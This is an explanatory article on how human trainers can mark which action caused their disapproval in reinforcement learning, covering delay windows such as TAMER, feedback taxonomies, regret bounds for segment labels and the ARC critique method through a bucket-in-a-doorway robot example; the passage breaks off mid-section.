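# Letting trainers mark the responsible action when they disapprove

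## What it means to mark the responsible action

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or a robot) learns how to act from signals about how well it is doing. Engineers usually write software that produces these signals. When they cannot, or when the software would miss something important, a human trainer can watch the agent and approve or disapprove of what it does.

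Disapproval is easy to give but carries little information. By the time the trainer objects, the agent has usually done many things, and it is unclear from the objection which one was at fault. To mark the responsible action, the trainer points to the moment, the stretch of behaviour, the object or the part of the camera image that the disapproval is about. Learning should then need fewer examples, because the algorithm no longer has to infer what the trainer objected to. But the trainer has more to do, and may point to the wrong thing.

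### A bucket in a doorway

A household robot is cleaning a flat, acting once a second for 12 steps. At step 3 it leaves a bucket of water in a doorway and moves on to wipe a table. At step 9 the door swings open and knocks the bucket over. At step 12 the trainer notices the water and presses a button that means "bad".

The state at each step is the description of the situation that the robot has to go on: where it stands, what it holds, where the bucket is. The action is what it does in that state. The 12 states and actions in order make up the trajectory. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and to learn is to change the policy. Researchers usually add two more parts, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, and call the whole a Markov decision process. Poole and Lee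 (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review of learning from human signals, give the agent's goal as maximising the return from each step t onwards:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

R is the reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot's reward function has a term for clean surfaces but none for buckets. Then the button press is the only sign that anything went wrong. The press is evaluative feedback, a judgement of good or bad that doesn't specify what the robot should have done. ("Put the bucket against the wall" would be a correction, which gives more information.) The credit-assignment problem is working out which earlier actions were responsible for a judgement or an outcome. Here the responsible action is step 3, but the robot can't tell that from the button press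 alone.

### What an algorithm does without a mark

One could treat the press as a reward of −1 that arrives after step 12, and leave the rest to ordinary reinforcement learning. With γ at 0.9, the return from step 12 is −1, the return from step 3 is about −0.39 and the return from step 1 is about −0.31. Every step gets some of the blame, and the harmless wiping at the end gets the most. Repetition can correct this, because runs with a bucket in the doorway end badly more often than runs without one, and the difference shows after enough runs. But that takes more runs than any trainer will sit through. Poole and Lee note that learning can take millions of samples even in environments that people find simple, such as Atari games.

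Delay can also cancel the benefit of having a trainer. In the maze experiments of *DQN-TAMER* (2018), adding human feedback to a standard learning algorithm's reward improved its performance when the feedback came immediately, but when it came late, the algorithm did about as well as it had with no human feedback.

The best-known alternative is TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback for action a in state s, then picks the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future feedback. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer, unlike a reward function, has already thought about an action's long-term effects and responds to it within moments. On this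 view, the trainer does the hard part of credit assignment, and the algorithm only has to account for the trainer's reaction time.

It does so with a probability density f over the delay, that is, over how long ago the judged action happened. Take a step that began b seconds before the feedback and ended a seconds before it. The credit for that step is the probability that the trainer meant it:

credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

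The credits of all recent steps sum to 1 because Knox and Stone assume that each signal targets exactly one action. They acknowledge that this assumption will sometimes be false, but expect little harm because the credit is spread over several recent steps anyway. They also set f to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, which is faster than people can react. They plot one example of f, a gamma density with parameters 2.0 and 0.28 and a mean of just over half a second. In their Mountain Car experiment, a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, acting about every 150 milliseconds. There they spread credit evenly over delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which covers three or four actions. In Tetris, the agent acted less than once a second, so trainers could judge each placement directly and the algorithm needed no density.

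*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network to learn from screen images. For each recent step, its algorithm computes the same integral, written w, and reduces the weighted error w·[Ĥ(s, a) − h]², where h is the trainer's feedback. The algorithm spreads w evenly over delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. Steps outside that window get a weight of zero, and the algorithm skips them.

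The table applies these three densities to the bucket, with the trainer pressing the button just as step 12 ends. Step 12 therefore falls between 0 and 1 second before the press, and step 3 between 9 and 10 seconds before it.

| Delay density | Step 3 | Step 9 | Step 10 | Step 11 | Step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.2 to 0.6 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gamma (2.0, 0.28) | practically 0 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 12% | 87% |
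| Uniform, 0.2 to 4 s | 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 21% |

All three miss step 3. Under the widest, the robot learns that the trainer dislikes table-wiping. On its next run it is less likely to wipe the table but just as likely as before to leave the bucket in the doorway. Later runs don't by themselves shift the blame to the earlier action, because a TAMER agent considers only the feedback it predicts for its next action.

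A wider window only partly fixes the problem. If the uniform density extends to 10 seconds, step 3 receives about 10% of the credit, and the other 90% goes to nine steps that did not cause the disapproval. The wider window also makes credit assignment less precise for every judgement the trainer gives promptly.

There is one good piece of evidence for widening. Warnell and colleagues had nine people train agents to play the Atari game Bowling for 15 minutes each, and six of the nine ended with an agent that bowled better than they did. In a small follow-up, the 4-second window beat the gamma density. Warnell and colleagues think this is probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell, which put their feedback 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. The follow-up compared nine trainers with eight, in a single game. Bowling also suits a fixed window unusually well, because the ball always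 takes about the same time to reach the pins. By contrast, a door may open six seconds after the robot has put the bucket down, or the next morning. Poole and Lee describe the choice of the best density as unclear and largely unexplored.

Two delays can separate an action from the trainer's disapproval. The first is the trainer's reaction time, which is short and regular enough for a delay window to handle. The second is the time between the action and the harm it causes. Knox and Stone's argument also covers this delay if the trainer foresees the harm. A trainer who sees the bucket put down in the doorway and presses the button at step 4 doesn't need to mark the action. The argument fails if the trainer was in another room or didn't think about the door. Knox and Stone leave these tasks, where the behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late, to future work.

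### A judgement plus a pointer

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and arrived at a definition that makes the missing piece visible. They treat an item of feedback as a mapping from a target to a value. The value is the judgement, for instance −1. The target is what the judgement applies to, and it can be anything from one action in one state to every possible trajectory. A marked message is therefore a pair:

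message = (h, p)

where h is the judgement and p is the pointer. When the trainer only presses a button, the algorithm receives h and a clock time and has to supply p itself. Metz and colleagues call the procedure that turns raw input into a target and a value a translation algorithm. TAMER's delay window is a translation algorithm that works out the target from the clock alone.

For the bucket, the trainer could send any of these:

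- (−1, step 3), a mark on a timestep;
- (−1, steps 2 to 4), a mark on a segment, in which the robot carries the bucket to the doorway, sets it down and turns away;
- (−1, the bucket), a mark on an object;
- (−1, a box around the foot of the doorway in the image from step 3), a mark on an image region.

The timestep is the most exact of the four marks and the easiest to get wrong, since a trainer who is off by one second blames the wrong action. The segment allows for that error but narrows the twelve candidate actions only to three. An object mark on the bucket rules out everything the robot did with the table, but leaves unclear whether the trainer objects to where the bucket stood, how full it was or that the robot used it at all. The image region, which trainers draw as a box in methods such as EXPAND, can indicate a time as well as a place if the trainer draws on the right image.

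Marking a step or a segment shows the learner which action was at fault, while marking an object or a region shows which part of the scene made the action a fault, and so what to look out for in other rooms with other doors. Metz and colleagues call the first instance-level feedback, which concerns particular states or actions, and the second feature-level feedback, which concerns some aspect of them. One remark can give both kinds, as in their example of a household robot's owner who complains about the way the robot handled a duster and adds that it could have damaged the delicate glasses.

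Marking the responsible action is also different from grading how bad it was, though the two are easy to confuse because researchers call both annotations. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, compare plain approval, where a person accepts or rejects an action, with "annotated approval", where the person also grades the damage. In their example, breaking a vase on a carpet is mild and breaking it on a hard floor is severe. The robot assigns a penalty of 10 to a rejected action, or 5 if the person says the damage was mild. The grade therefore changes what the robot learns, but it doesn't identify which action was responsible. If a person rejects step 12 and grades the damage as severe, the robot still can't tell whether step 3 was to blame.

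In Anand and Saisubramanian's method, the person does not need to point to an action, because the robot selects particular actions in particular states and asks about each. If it asks whether it may put a bucket down in a doorway, a plain "no" is enough. Metz and colleagues call this kind of feedback reactive, and call it proactive when the person chooses the target. The weakness of reactive feedback is that it depends on which questions the robot asks. A robot that has not yet learned that doorways matter may take a long time to ask about one, whereas the trainer with wet feet knows roughly where to look.

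### Episodes, segments and steps

Published taxonomies sort feedback by how much behaviour one judgement covers. Metz and colleagues call this temporal granularity and distinguish four levels: a single state or action, a segment, an episode (one complete run of a task), and the agent's behaviour as a whole. They stress that these levels are points on a continuous scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also lists granularity among the attributes of feedback, but uses the label "episode" only for feedback that requires entire episodes. This restriction is useful because the span a person watches can differ from the span they judge. The survey describes a method that asks for judgements on single steps but groups the questions by episode, so that people see each step in context and can answer more easily.

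In the bucket example, the episode-level judgement "that run went badly" is true, but it leaves 12 candidates for the responsible action. A segment label on steps 2 to 4 narrows them to three, and a step label narrows them to one.

The unmarked button press at step 12 doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. Its timing suggests a judgement on a step, but its meaning is closer to a judgement on the episode, since the trainer knows only that the floor is wet and the robot has been at work. An algorithm with a delay window goes by the timing, which causes the error in the table. An algorithm that treated every press as a judgement on the whole episode would avoid that error but lose the precision of every prompt press. A mark lets the trainer specify which level they mean.

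### Side effects and the word "immediate"

The spilled water is what researchers call a negative side effect, meaning damage that an agent does while pursuing its task and that its reward function does not cover. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give examples from real products, such as a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. They define the term broadly, as any undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects when the agent operates in the open world.

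Later work in the same line is narrower in scope. Anand and Saisubramanian say they follow an earlier paper in defining negative side effects as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects" of an agent's actions. They also assume that human feedback is immediate and accurate whenever it comes. Read literally, their definition excludes the bucket example, because the flood, though undesired and absent from the robot's model, comes six steps after the action that caused it.

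The trainer objected to the flood and may never have seen the bucket standing in the doorway. Calling the bucket's position the side effect, and the flood its consequence, therefore does little to help the trainer. One could keep the definition this way, since the bucket's position is an immediate effect, and it is a reasonable description of the physics.

The narrow definition has a practical motive. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot learns a penalty for each action in each state, and it can do this by simple classification if every label is attached to the action that deserves it. Such a penalty can express the bucket mistake, since "put the bucket down" in the state "standing in a doorway" is one action in one state. The robot lacks only the label for that action. If the trainer correctly marks step 3, the robot gets that label, and the delayed side effect becomes a problem that the existing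 method already solves.

The broader overview also mentions delay only in passing. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity, observability, and whether they prevent the agent from finishing its task, but not by the time between action and harm. Elsewhere they mention that feedback may be delayed, and that the side effects of recommender and decision-support systems on health, the climate or people's thinking "may not be immediate". They also point out that when several agents act together, someone has to identify the one whose action did the damage, which applies to a small degree in the bucket example because somebody opened the door.

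### Gain, effort and misplacement

Whether to ask a trainer for marks depends on three quantities. The first is the gain, which is how much sooner or better the agent learns when the mark is correct. In the bucket example, one labelled example replaces however many floods the agent would otherwise need to distinguish step 3 from the steps around it. The gain is close to nothing for a Tetris agent whose trainer judges each move as it happens.

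Marking the responsible action takes effort from the trainer. Metz and colleagues list "ease" among their seven criteria for good feedback and define it by the time and mental work that feedback demands. Proactive feedback does badly on this criterion because the person has to pay attention and find the place worth commenting on. Reporting the incident took one button press, but to mark step 3 the trainer has to remember or replay at least nine seconds of behaviour. Anand and Saisubramanian's algorithm includes a value for the effort each format of feedback takes. The robot needs these values before it starts asking for feedback, either from an expert or from earlier interactions with the user.

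The risk of misplacement is that the trainer marks something other than the cause. Suppose the trainer saw the door hit the bucket and marks step 9. The learner then puts all the blame on whatever the robot was doing to the table in that second. The 4-second delay window would also have blamed only the wrong steps, so here the bad mark is hardly worse than no mark, apart from the wasted work. The bad mark does more harm when the alternative is an algorithm that would eventually have found step 3 by comparing many runs. Scattered errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but if people keep choosing the moment when the harm became visible, their errors do not cancel, and more marks only strengthen the learner's wrong answer.

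Let q be the chance that a mark is misplaced, G the gain from a correct one, L the loss from a misplaced one and c the cost of the trainer's effort, all in the same units. Asking for a mark then pays when

(1 − q)·G − q·L > c

Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is accurate, which sets q to zero and leaves only gain and cost to compare. This assumption may be close to true when the trainer judges the agent on the spot. It is least likely to hold when the harm comes long after its cause, which is also when G is largest.

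## Theory: how much a localized label can teach

How much a correct mark helps depends on what the algorithm could have learned from many runs judged without marks. Theorists have studied a simplified version of this question, in which each judgement covers a stretch of behaviour that can be long or short. Their results depend heavily on whether the trainer gives a numerical score or only a yes or no.

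### One label per segment

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides an episode of H steps into m segments of equal length. The agent sees every state and action but no rewards, and it receives one label at the end of each segment. Setting m = 1 gives one label for the whole episode, and m = H gives one for every step.

Each action in each state has a hidden reward between −r_max and r_max, and the label depends on x, the total reward of the segment. A sum label is x itself plus some random noise from each step. A binary label is a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the probability of a thumbs up is

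μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, gives 50% for a total of 0, 73% for a total of 1 and 99.75% for a total of 6.

Du and colleagues measure learning by regret, the reward that the agent loses over K episodes because it did not follow the best policy from the start:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V*(s₁) − Vₖ(s₁)]

Here V*(s₁) is the expected total reward of the best policy from the starting state, and Vₖ(s₁) is the expected total reward of the policy the agent used in episode k. An upper bound on regret guarantees a limit on how much one algorithm loses, while a lower bound is a loss that no algorithm can avoid on the hardest problems of that kind.

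With binary labels, the upper bound contains the factor exp(H·r_max/(2m)), and the lower bound contains almost the same factor. With sum labels, both bounds depend on m only through a logarithm. The table gives the binary factor for a 24-step episode with r_max = 1.

| Segments (m) | Steps per segment | exp(H·r_max/(2m)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | about 163,000 |
| 4 | 6 | about 20 |
| 24 | 1 | about 1.6 |

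These are factors in bounds, not measured losses. With rewards between −1 and 1, even the worst policy loses at most 48 per episode, so a loss 163,000 times larger is impossible. A factor of that size makes the guarantee uninformative until the agent has run an enormous number of episodes. Other terms in the bounds also change with m. The lower bound includes √m, which grows as the segments get shorter, so going from 4 segments to 24 improves that bound about fivefold rather than about twelvefold.

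### Why a yes or no saturates

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 on each step, or 0 if it makes a mistake. If one label covers 24 steps, a single mistake lowers the total from 24 to 23. This raises the probability of a thumbs down from about 4 in 100 billion to about 10 in 100 billion, so in practice the trainer always approves the run, with or without the mistake. If the label covers six steps, the mistake raises the probability from 0.25% to 0.67%, which an algorithm could detect with many labels. If the label covers only the step with the mistake, the probability rises from 27% to 50%.

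The exponential factor comes from the slope of the sigmoid, which is 1/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ + 2). Where the slope is small, a difference in reward hardly changes the label. The number of labels needed to detect a given small difference is proportional to the inverse of the slope, roughly eˣ, and the regret grows with the square root of that number. Since x can be as large as H·r_max/m, the square root can reach exp(H·r_max/(2m)).

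Sums have no flat region, so totals of 23 and 24 differ by 1 however long the segment is. The agent only needs to estimate the expected total for a whole episode. Shorter segments produce more numbers, but each number covers less of the episode, and Du and colleagues find that these two effects cancel.

The exponential lower bound seems to apply to a trainer's disapproval, which is a yes or no, but it comes from an unusual problem. A good first action earns r_max on every step to the end, and a bad one earns slightly less on every step. The imagined trainer judges both on a fixed scale where both are excellent. A real trainer may well raise their standard as the agent improves, which would keep the judgements near the steep middle of the curve.

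Du and colleagues also ran simulations with episodes of 100 steps, r_max = 0.5 and between 1 and 100 segments, repeating each setting 20 times. With binary labels, regret over 30,000 episodes rose steeply as they reduced the number of segments from 20 to 1. With sums, on a smaller problem, it stayed nearly flat. A program drew the binary labels from the same sigmoid that the theorem assumes, so the runs test the mathematics but not whether people judge this way. The algorithm explores by adding random noise whose variance contains the same exponential, which may explain part of the rise.

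### Cutting where the trainer points

A trainer who marks steps 2 to 4 of a 12-step run divides it into unequal parts. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such segments. It also drops the assumption that the agent can list all its states. In this version, d known features describe each action in each state, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features, so the agent can apply what it learns to states it has never visited. The exponential factor remains with binary labels, and the lower bound now has an exactly matching exponent when r_max is at least 1/2. As before, m hardly matters with sums.

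In the version with unequal segments, the algorithm looks at the finished trajectory, decides where to cut it and then receives a binary label for each piece. A piece of length ℓ contributes

e^(ℓ·r_max) + 2 + e^(−ℓ·r_max)

to a total whose square root appears in the regret bound. For the 12-step bucket episode with r_max = 1, three equal segments of four steps give a square root of about 13. Cutting out steps 2 to 4 leaves pieces of one, three and eight steps, and the square root is about 55. Nearly all of it comes from the eight-step remainder, on which a yes or no label has saturated.

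So the cut that isolates the bucket has the worse bound. This makes sense because the bound describes a learner that has to work out the rewards of everything the agent does, with no hint about where the trouble lies. The model leaves out the trainer's knowledge that something went wrong around step 3, which is the whole reason for asking for a mark. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether equal cuts are the best or only look best under their method of proof.

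Liu and colleagues simulated problems with 30 states and six actions, varying m from 1 to 24, with 20 runs per setting and 20,000 episodes of 24 steps in each run. As m rose, regret fell substantially under binary labels but changed little under sums, though one of the two sum experiments used a much smaller problem. They then fixed the number of segments at four or six and moved the cuts. Equal segments had the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the cuts became more uneven, particularly when one segment was very long. Because they set r_max at 0.1, the exponential factor ranged only from about 3.3 at m = 1 to 1.05 at m = 24. The simulations support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence for the rapid growth in the table above.

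### When one label for the whole run is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) seem to contradict all this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, where they prove that labels on whole trajectories can be nearly as informative as labels on every step. They consider offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and tries nothing new. Each trajectory is labeled with its total reward, given as a number.

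Their method first splits the recordings into two halves. On the first half, the algorithm looks for a reward function whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible. On the second half it fills in the missing step rewards with this function and hands the result to any standard offline algorithm. When the fitted function is used to value a policy, the error is at most on the order of

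H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n)

where n is the number of trajectories, N the number of candidate reward functions and δ the chance that the guarantee fails.

C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the recordings contain that action in that state. Earlier analyses compared whole trajectories, which is far more demanding. Suppose the recorded agent chose between two actions at random at each of 12 steps, the choices did not affect the state, and the policy of interest always picks the first action. At each step, the first action is twice as common under the policy as in the recordings, so C is 2. The whole sequence of 12 first actions is 4,096 times as common under the policy as in the recordings.

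It is surprising that totals are enough, because errors can cancel. A fitted reward function might be 5 too high in the first half of a run and 5 too low in the second, and still match the total. Jia and colleagues address this with the Markov property, which means that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. Among recordings that pass through the same state halfway, different first halves occur with different second halves. If the error in the first half varied from run to run, some totals would be wrong and the function would not fit the data. The error must therefore be nearly constant on each side of that state, so the errors cancel for every policy that passes through it. The method may still put a reward on the wrong step, but it gets the value of policies right.

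The two results agree when the labels are of the same kind. Jia and colleagues use numerical totals, and Du and colleagues also find that finer labels hardly help when the totals are numerical. When Jia and colleagues replace the totals with choices between two trajectories, their bound also contains an exponential, e^(2·V_max), where V_max is the largest total reward an episode can have. They regard this exponential as a fundamental feature of the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the sigmoid to the difference between two totals.

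The number of steps therefore matters only insofar as it changes how much reward a single yes or no has to cover. If the total reward of an episode always lies between −1 and 1, the factor of Du and colleagues is only about 1.6, even at m = 1. The bucket episode meets this condition if the flood gives a reward of −1 and everything else gives 0. Its total is then either 0 or −1, so the chance of a thumbs down is 50% or 73% respectively, and a judgement on the whole run is far from saturated.

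A signal that is "nearly as informative" can still require substantially more data. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) analyze how much more data a learner needs when one total replaces H step rewards. With good coverage, coming within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, one factor of H more than with a reward at every step. They prove a matching lower bound on a problem with two actions and deterministic transitions, so the extra factor comes purely from combining the reward information into one number. For a 12-step episode, this suggests about 12 times as many trajectories, ignoring constants.

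The number of trajectories needed to learn can become prohibitive when one bad step spoils the whole episode. Ren and Xie call this the all-success objective: the episode scores 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Any offline learner may then need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, where H is the number of steps. That is about 4,000 for 12 steps and 17 million for 24. For example, if an agent picks at random between two actions at each step, and only one is right, practically every run fails and is labeled 0. If a trainer instead marks one randomly chosen mistake in each failed run, each mark rules out one wrong action, and it takes about 37 marks on average to cover all 12 steps. A cleaning robot that already does most things properly is far from this worst case, because its failures are rare enough to be informative. Marks should help most early in training, when every run contains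 several mistakes.

For online learning, in which the agent gathers its own experience as it learns, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that whole-episode rewards suffice for many problems. The number of episodes needed grows as H³/ε² times a measure of how widely the agent's possible behaviour is spread. But the paper also gives a problem with two-step episodes in which learning from whole-episode rewards takes a number of samples exponential in d, the number of features behind the reward, while learning from step rewards takes only about d²/ε². It also shows that an online agent that first fits a reward function and then uses it to explore, much as in the offline method, may never gather the data that would correct the fit. A trainer who watches a robot learn is in the online setting, so the reassuring offline result does not automatically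 apply.

### What the models leave out

Du and colleagues assume a label for every segment. A trainer who marks only step 3 of twelve has labelled one step, so someone must decide how to treat the other eleven. An algorithm that treats unmarked steps as approved gets twelve labels from one mark. However, this doubles the harm of a misplaced mark, because it labels a blameless action as bad and the responsible one as good. The closest theoretical setting is the partial supervision in *The Critical Horizon* (2026), where labels arrive at every k-th step. That schedule fixes the labelled steps in advance, whereas a trainer picks the step that looks responsible.

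The bounds also treat labels as free. Du and colleagues acknowledge that more segments mean more questions for people to answer, but regret counts episodes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives an idea of the difference with an assistant that reasons through a legal question in 12 steps: labelling the process takes 12 judgements, and labelling the outcome takes one. A rough calculation brings the cost in. If the trainer can afford only a fixed number of labels, shorter segments leave fewer episodes to learn from, and the average loss per episode in the lower bound becomes proportional to

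m · exp(H·r_max/(2m))

For H = 24 and r_max = 1, this is about 80 with 4 segments, 33 with 12 and 40 with 24. Two-step segments are best, so labelling every step is not worth it if every label takes the same effort, even under a bound that strongly favours short segments.

Delayed harm raises a different problem, because the label on a segment depends only on the reward earned inside it. Suppose the bucket episode is split into four segments of three steps. The flood happens in steps 7 to 9, so that segment tends to get the thumbs down. The robot set the bucket down in steps 1 to 3, but nothing bad happened then, so that segment draws no extra disapproval. Both labels are correct by the model's definition. The algorithm is supposed to find the cause by planning. It is given or learns which states lead to which others, and can use this to work out that a bucket in a doorway tends to lead to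 a flood. This works only if the robot's description of the situation includes the bucket and the robot has seen the door open often enough. A TAMER agent cannot find the cause this way because it doesn't add up future feedback.

A trainer who marks step 3 is therefore giving a different kind of label from the one in the theorems. They have done the planning themselves and report the result. Jia and colleagues have a theorem that fits this kind of label better. It concerns the advantage of an action,

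A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the expected total reward from here on if the agent takes action a and then carries on as usual, and V is the expected total if it simply carries on as usual. They prove that an algorithm can use the advantage under any policy as a step reward and still arrive at the best policy. Using Q itself can go wrong. They construct a problem in which the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at least a third, on a scale where an episode's total lies between 0 and 1.

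Suppose the robot leaves the bucket in the doorway half the time, and the door then knocks it over 60% of the time. Before the robot sets the bucket down, V is −0.3. Putting it in the doorway has a Q of −0.6 and so an advantage of −0.3. While the robot wipes the table in the steps that follow, Q and V are both −0.6, so the advantage is 0. The advantage is therefore negative only at step 3, whereas Q is also negative for every harmless wipe until the door opens. Asking a trainer "Which action made things worse than they would otherwise have been?" is a request for an advantage, while "When were things going badly?" is a request for something closer to Q.

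### A hundred floods

None of these theorems covers a mark on the wrong step, but simple arithmetic with invented figures can show its effect. Suppose a trainer disapproves of 100 runs of the bucket episode. In each run, the cause is at step 3 and the spill happens at step 9, while the robot is wiping the table. The trainer marks one step per episode, and the learner counts the marks.

| How the blame is assigned | Step 3 | Step 9 | Each other step |
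|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, no marks | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 60% of marks right, the rest scattered | 60 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 40% of marks right, 60% on step 9 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

In the second row, 40 marks are wrong, but they are spread over 11 steps, so each innocent step collects about 4. When errors are spread out like this, step 3 stays ahead on average as long as more than one mark in 12 (about 8%) is right. Near that threshold, the lead is so small that the learner needs thousands of marks to detect it.

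In the third row they do not. After 1,000 episodes, the responsible action has 400 marks and the wrong step has 600. When all the errors fall on one step, more than half the marks must be right for the responsible action to come out ahead. The percentage of correct marks is therefore a poor guide to their value unless we also know where the wrong marks fall. If the errors were scattered, 40% would be ample.

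The amount of harm in the third row depends on how the learner uses the counts. A learner that changes only the most-blamed action stops wiping the table but keeps leaving the bucket in the doorway. A learner that avoids every action whose count is clearly above the even share of 8.3 stops doing both, which prevents the flood but leaves the table dirty.

When blame is spread evenly over the actions in each disapproved episode, adding approved episodes can help the learner single out the responsible action, but adding more disapproved ones cannot. Suppose the robot left the bucket in the doorway in all 100 disapproved episodes and in 20 of 100 approved ones, when the door happened to stay shut. Suppose also, changing the example slightly, that it was wiping the table at step 9 in 90 episodes of each kind. Each action gets −1 for every disapproved episode it appears in and +1 for every approved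 one, and its score is the average. Leaving the bucket in the doorway scores (20 − 100)/120, or about −0.67, while wiping the table scores 0, so the learner can identify the responsible action without any marks.

*The Critical Horizon* states the general principle that when labels cover only outcomes, any test of whether a step was correct has to rely on differences in how the outcomes are distributed. Without such differences, the comparison fails. If the robot leaves the bucket in the doorway on every run, there are no runs with a clear doorway to compare against. If it wipes the table at step 9 only on runs when the bucket is in the doorway, the two actions get the same score. Both are failures of coverage, which Jia and colleagues' result requires. In both cases, a correct mark identifies the responsible action when the comparison cannot.

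Approved episodes can also expose a misplaced mark. In the third row, 60 marks fall on wiping the table, but the robot also wiped the table in 90 of the 100 approved episodes. A learner that compares the two has good evidence that the marks are misplaced. This check works only if the trainer also signals approval, because a learner that receives only disapproval can't tell an episode the trainer liked from one nobody watched.

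## Simulated trainers who mark steps and stretches of behaviour

A simulated trainer is a program that stands in for the person. Researchers can run it hundreds of times, and because it usually has the right answer, they can measure how far the agent falls short. Experiments with simulated trainers can include labels attached to the wrong step and an agent that chooses which behaviour the trainer judges, both of which the theorems leave out.

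### Cutting a trajectory into good and bad pieces

In ARC, the method from *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), the agent proposes a trajectory and the trainer chooses where to cut it. The trainer marks the points where the behaviour turns from good to bad or back again, then labels each piece. Every step gets the label of its piece, so a few cuts produce many labels. In the bucket example, cuts before and after step 3 would give one bad label and eleven good ones.

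ARC uses these labels for inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from judgements or demonstrations to the reward function behind them. The Bayesian version gives each candidate reward function R a probability and updates it with every label. For action a in state s, the update uses

Pr(good | R) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / Z

Pr(bad | R) = 1 − e^(αQ(s, a)) / Z

As before, Q is the expected total reward, but now under R and with the best possible behaviour after action a. Z is the sum of e^(αQ) over all the actions available in that state. α sets how much the agent trusts the labels. At α = 0, every reward function predicts the labels equally well, so the agent learns nothing. At a high α, one label can be almost enough for the agent to choose between reward functions.

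Suppose there are only two candidates, one in which a flood has a reward of −1 and one in which it has a reward of 0. The robot can put the bucket in the doorway or against the wall, and then leaves it there. If the doorway leads to a flood 60% of the time, Q is −0.6 for the doorway and 0 for the wall under the first candidate. Under the second, Q is 0 for both, so either label has a 50% chance. With α = 10, the probability of a bad label on the doorway is 99.8% under the first candidate, so that label doubles the odds in favour of the first candidate. With α = 1, the probability is 65%, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.3.

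The formula compares an action only with the alternatives in the same state. Like the advantage, it therefore singles out step 3, whose Q-value already accounts for the flood at step 9, rather than the wiping that follows.

One weakness of the formula is that it divides probability among equally good actions. If two actions are both optimal, each has at most a 50% chance of being labelled good, although Cui and Niekum tell their trainer to label every optimal action good.

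The agent cannot list every possible reward function, so it samples them. It starts with a random one, changes it slightly, and keeps the change with a probability that depends on how well the new function explains the labels. The agent has to solve the whole planning problem again for each change, and Cui and Niekum name the computation this takes as a practical concern.

### Choosing what to show the trainer

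The agent prefers trajectories whose labels should change its belief the most. ARC measures a change of belief with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

In this formula, P is the belief after a label and Q is the belief before it. The expected information gain from a step is the average of the divergences that a good label and a bad label would cause, weighted by the probability of each label. If the current belief makes an action 99% likely to be good, a bad label would shift the belief a long way, but it adds little to the expected gain because the trainer will hardly ever give one.

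An agent with four actions has 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, too many to evaluate. Picking the most informative action at each step is cheaper, but it can produce a path that shuttles back and forth between two states, which a person would struggle to judge. Cui and Niekum instead draw reward functions from the current belief and work out the best behaviour under each. These trajectories at least pursue some consistent goal. The agent then adds up the expected gain of each,

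G = Σᵢ βⁱ · gain(sᵢ, aᵢ)

with β = 0.9, and proposes the trajectory with the highest total. The estimate for each step assumes that all earlier steps got their expected labels. Later estimates therefore rest on more guesses, and β gives them less weight.

In a small test on a 5×5 grid, Cui and Niekum let the agent ask about single actions chosen this way. The agent started with two demonstrations, and four questions reduced its policy loss, their measure of how far the learned behaviour falls short, from 60% to zero. It tended to ask about kinds of cell that it did not yet know about.

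In ARC, the agent therefore chooses the trajectory and the trainer chooses which part of it to mark. If none of the trajectories the agent proposes takes a bucket through a doorway, the trainer has no chance to object to that behaviour.

### Two cuts against eight demonstrations

For the main test, Cui and Niekum built 8×8 gridworlds, in which the agent moves up, down, left or right between cells. Each cell had a random combination of features, and its reward was a weighted sum of them. The worlds had 8, 16, 32 or 48 features, with 100 experiments for each number of features. The simulated trainer knew the true rewards and labelled a step good if the optimal policy would have taken it. Eight-step trajectories needed two cuts on average.

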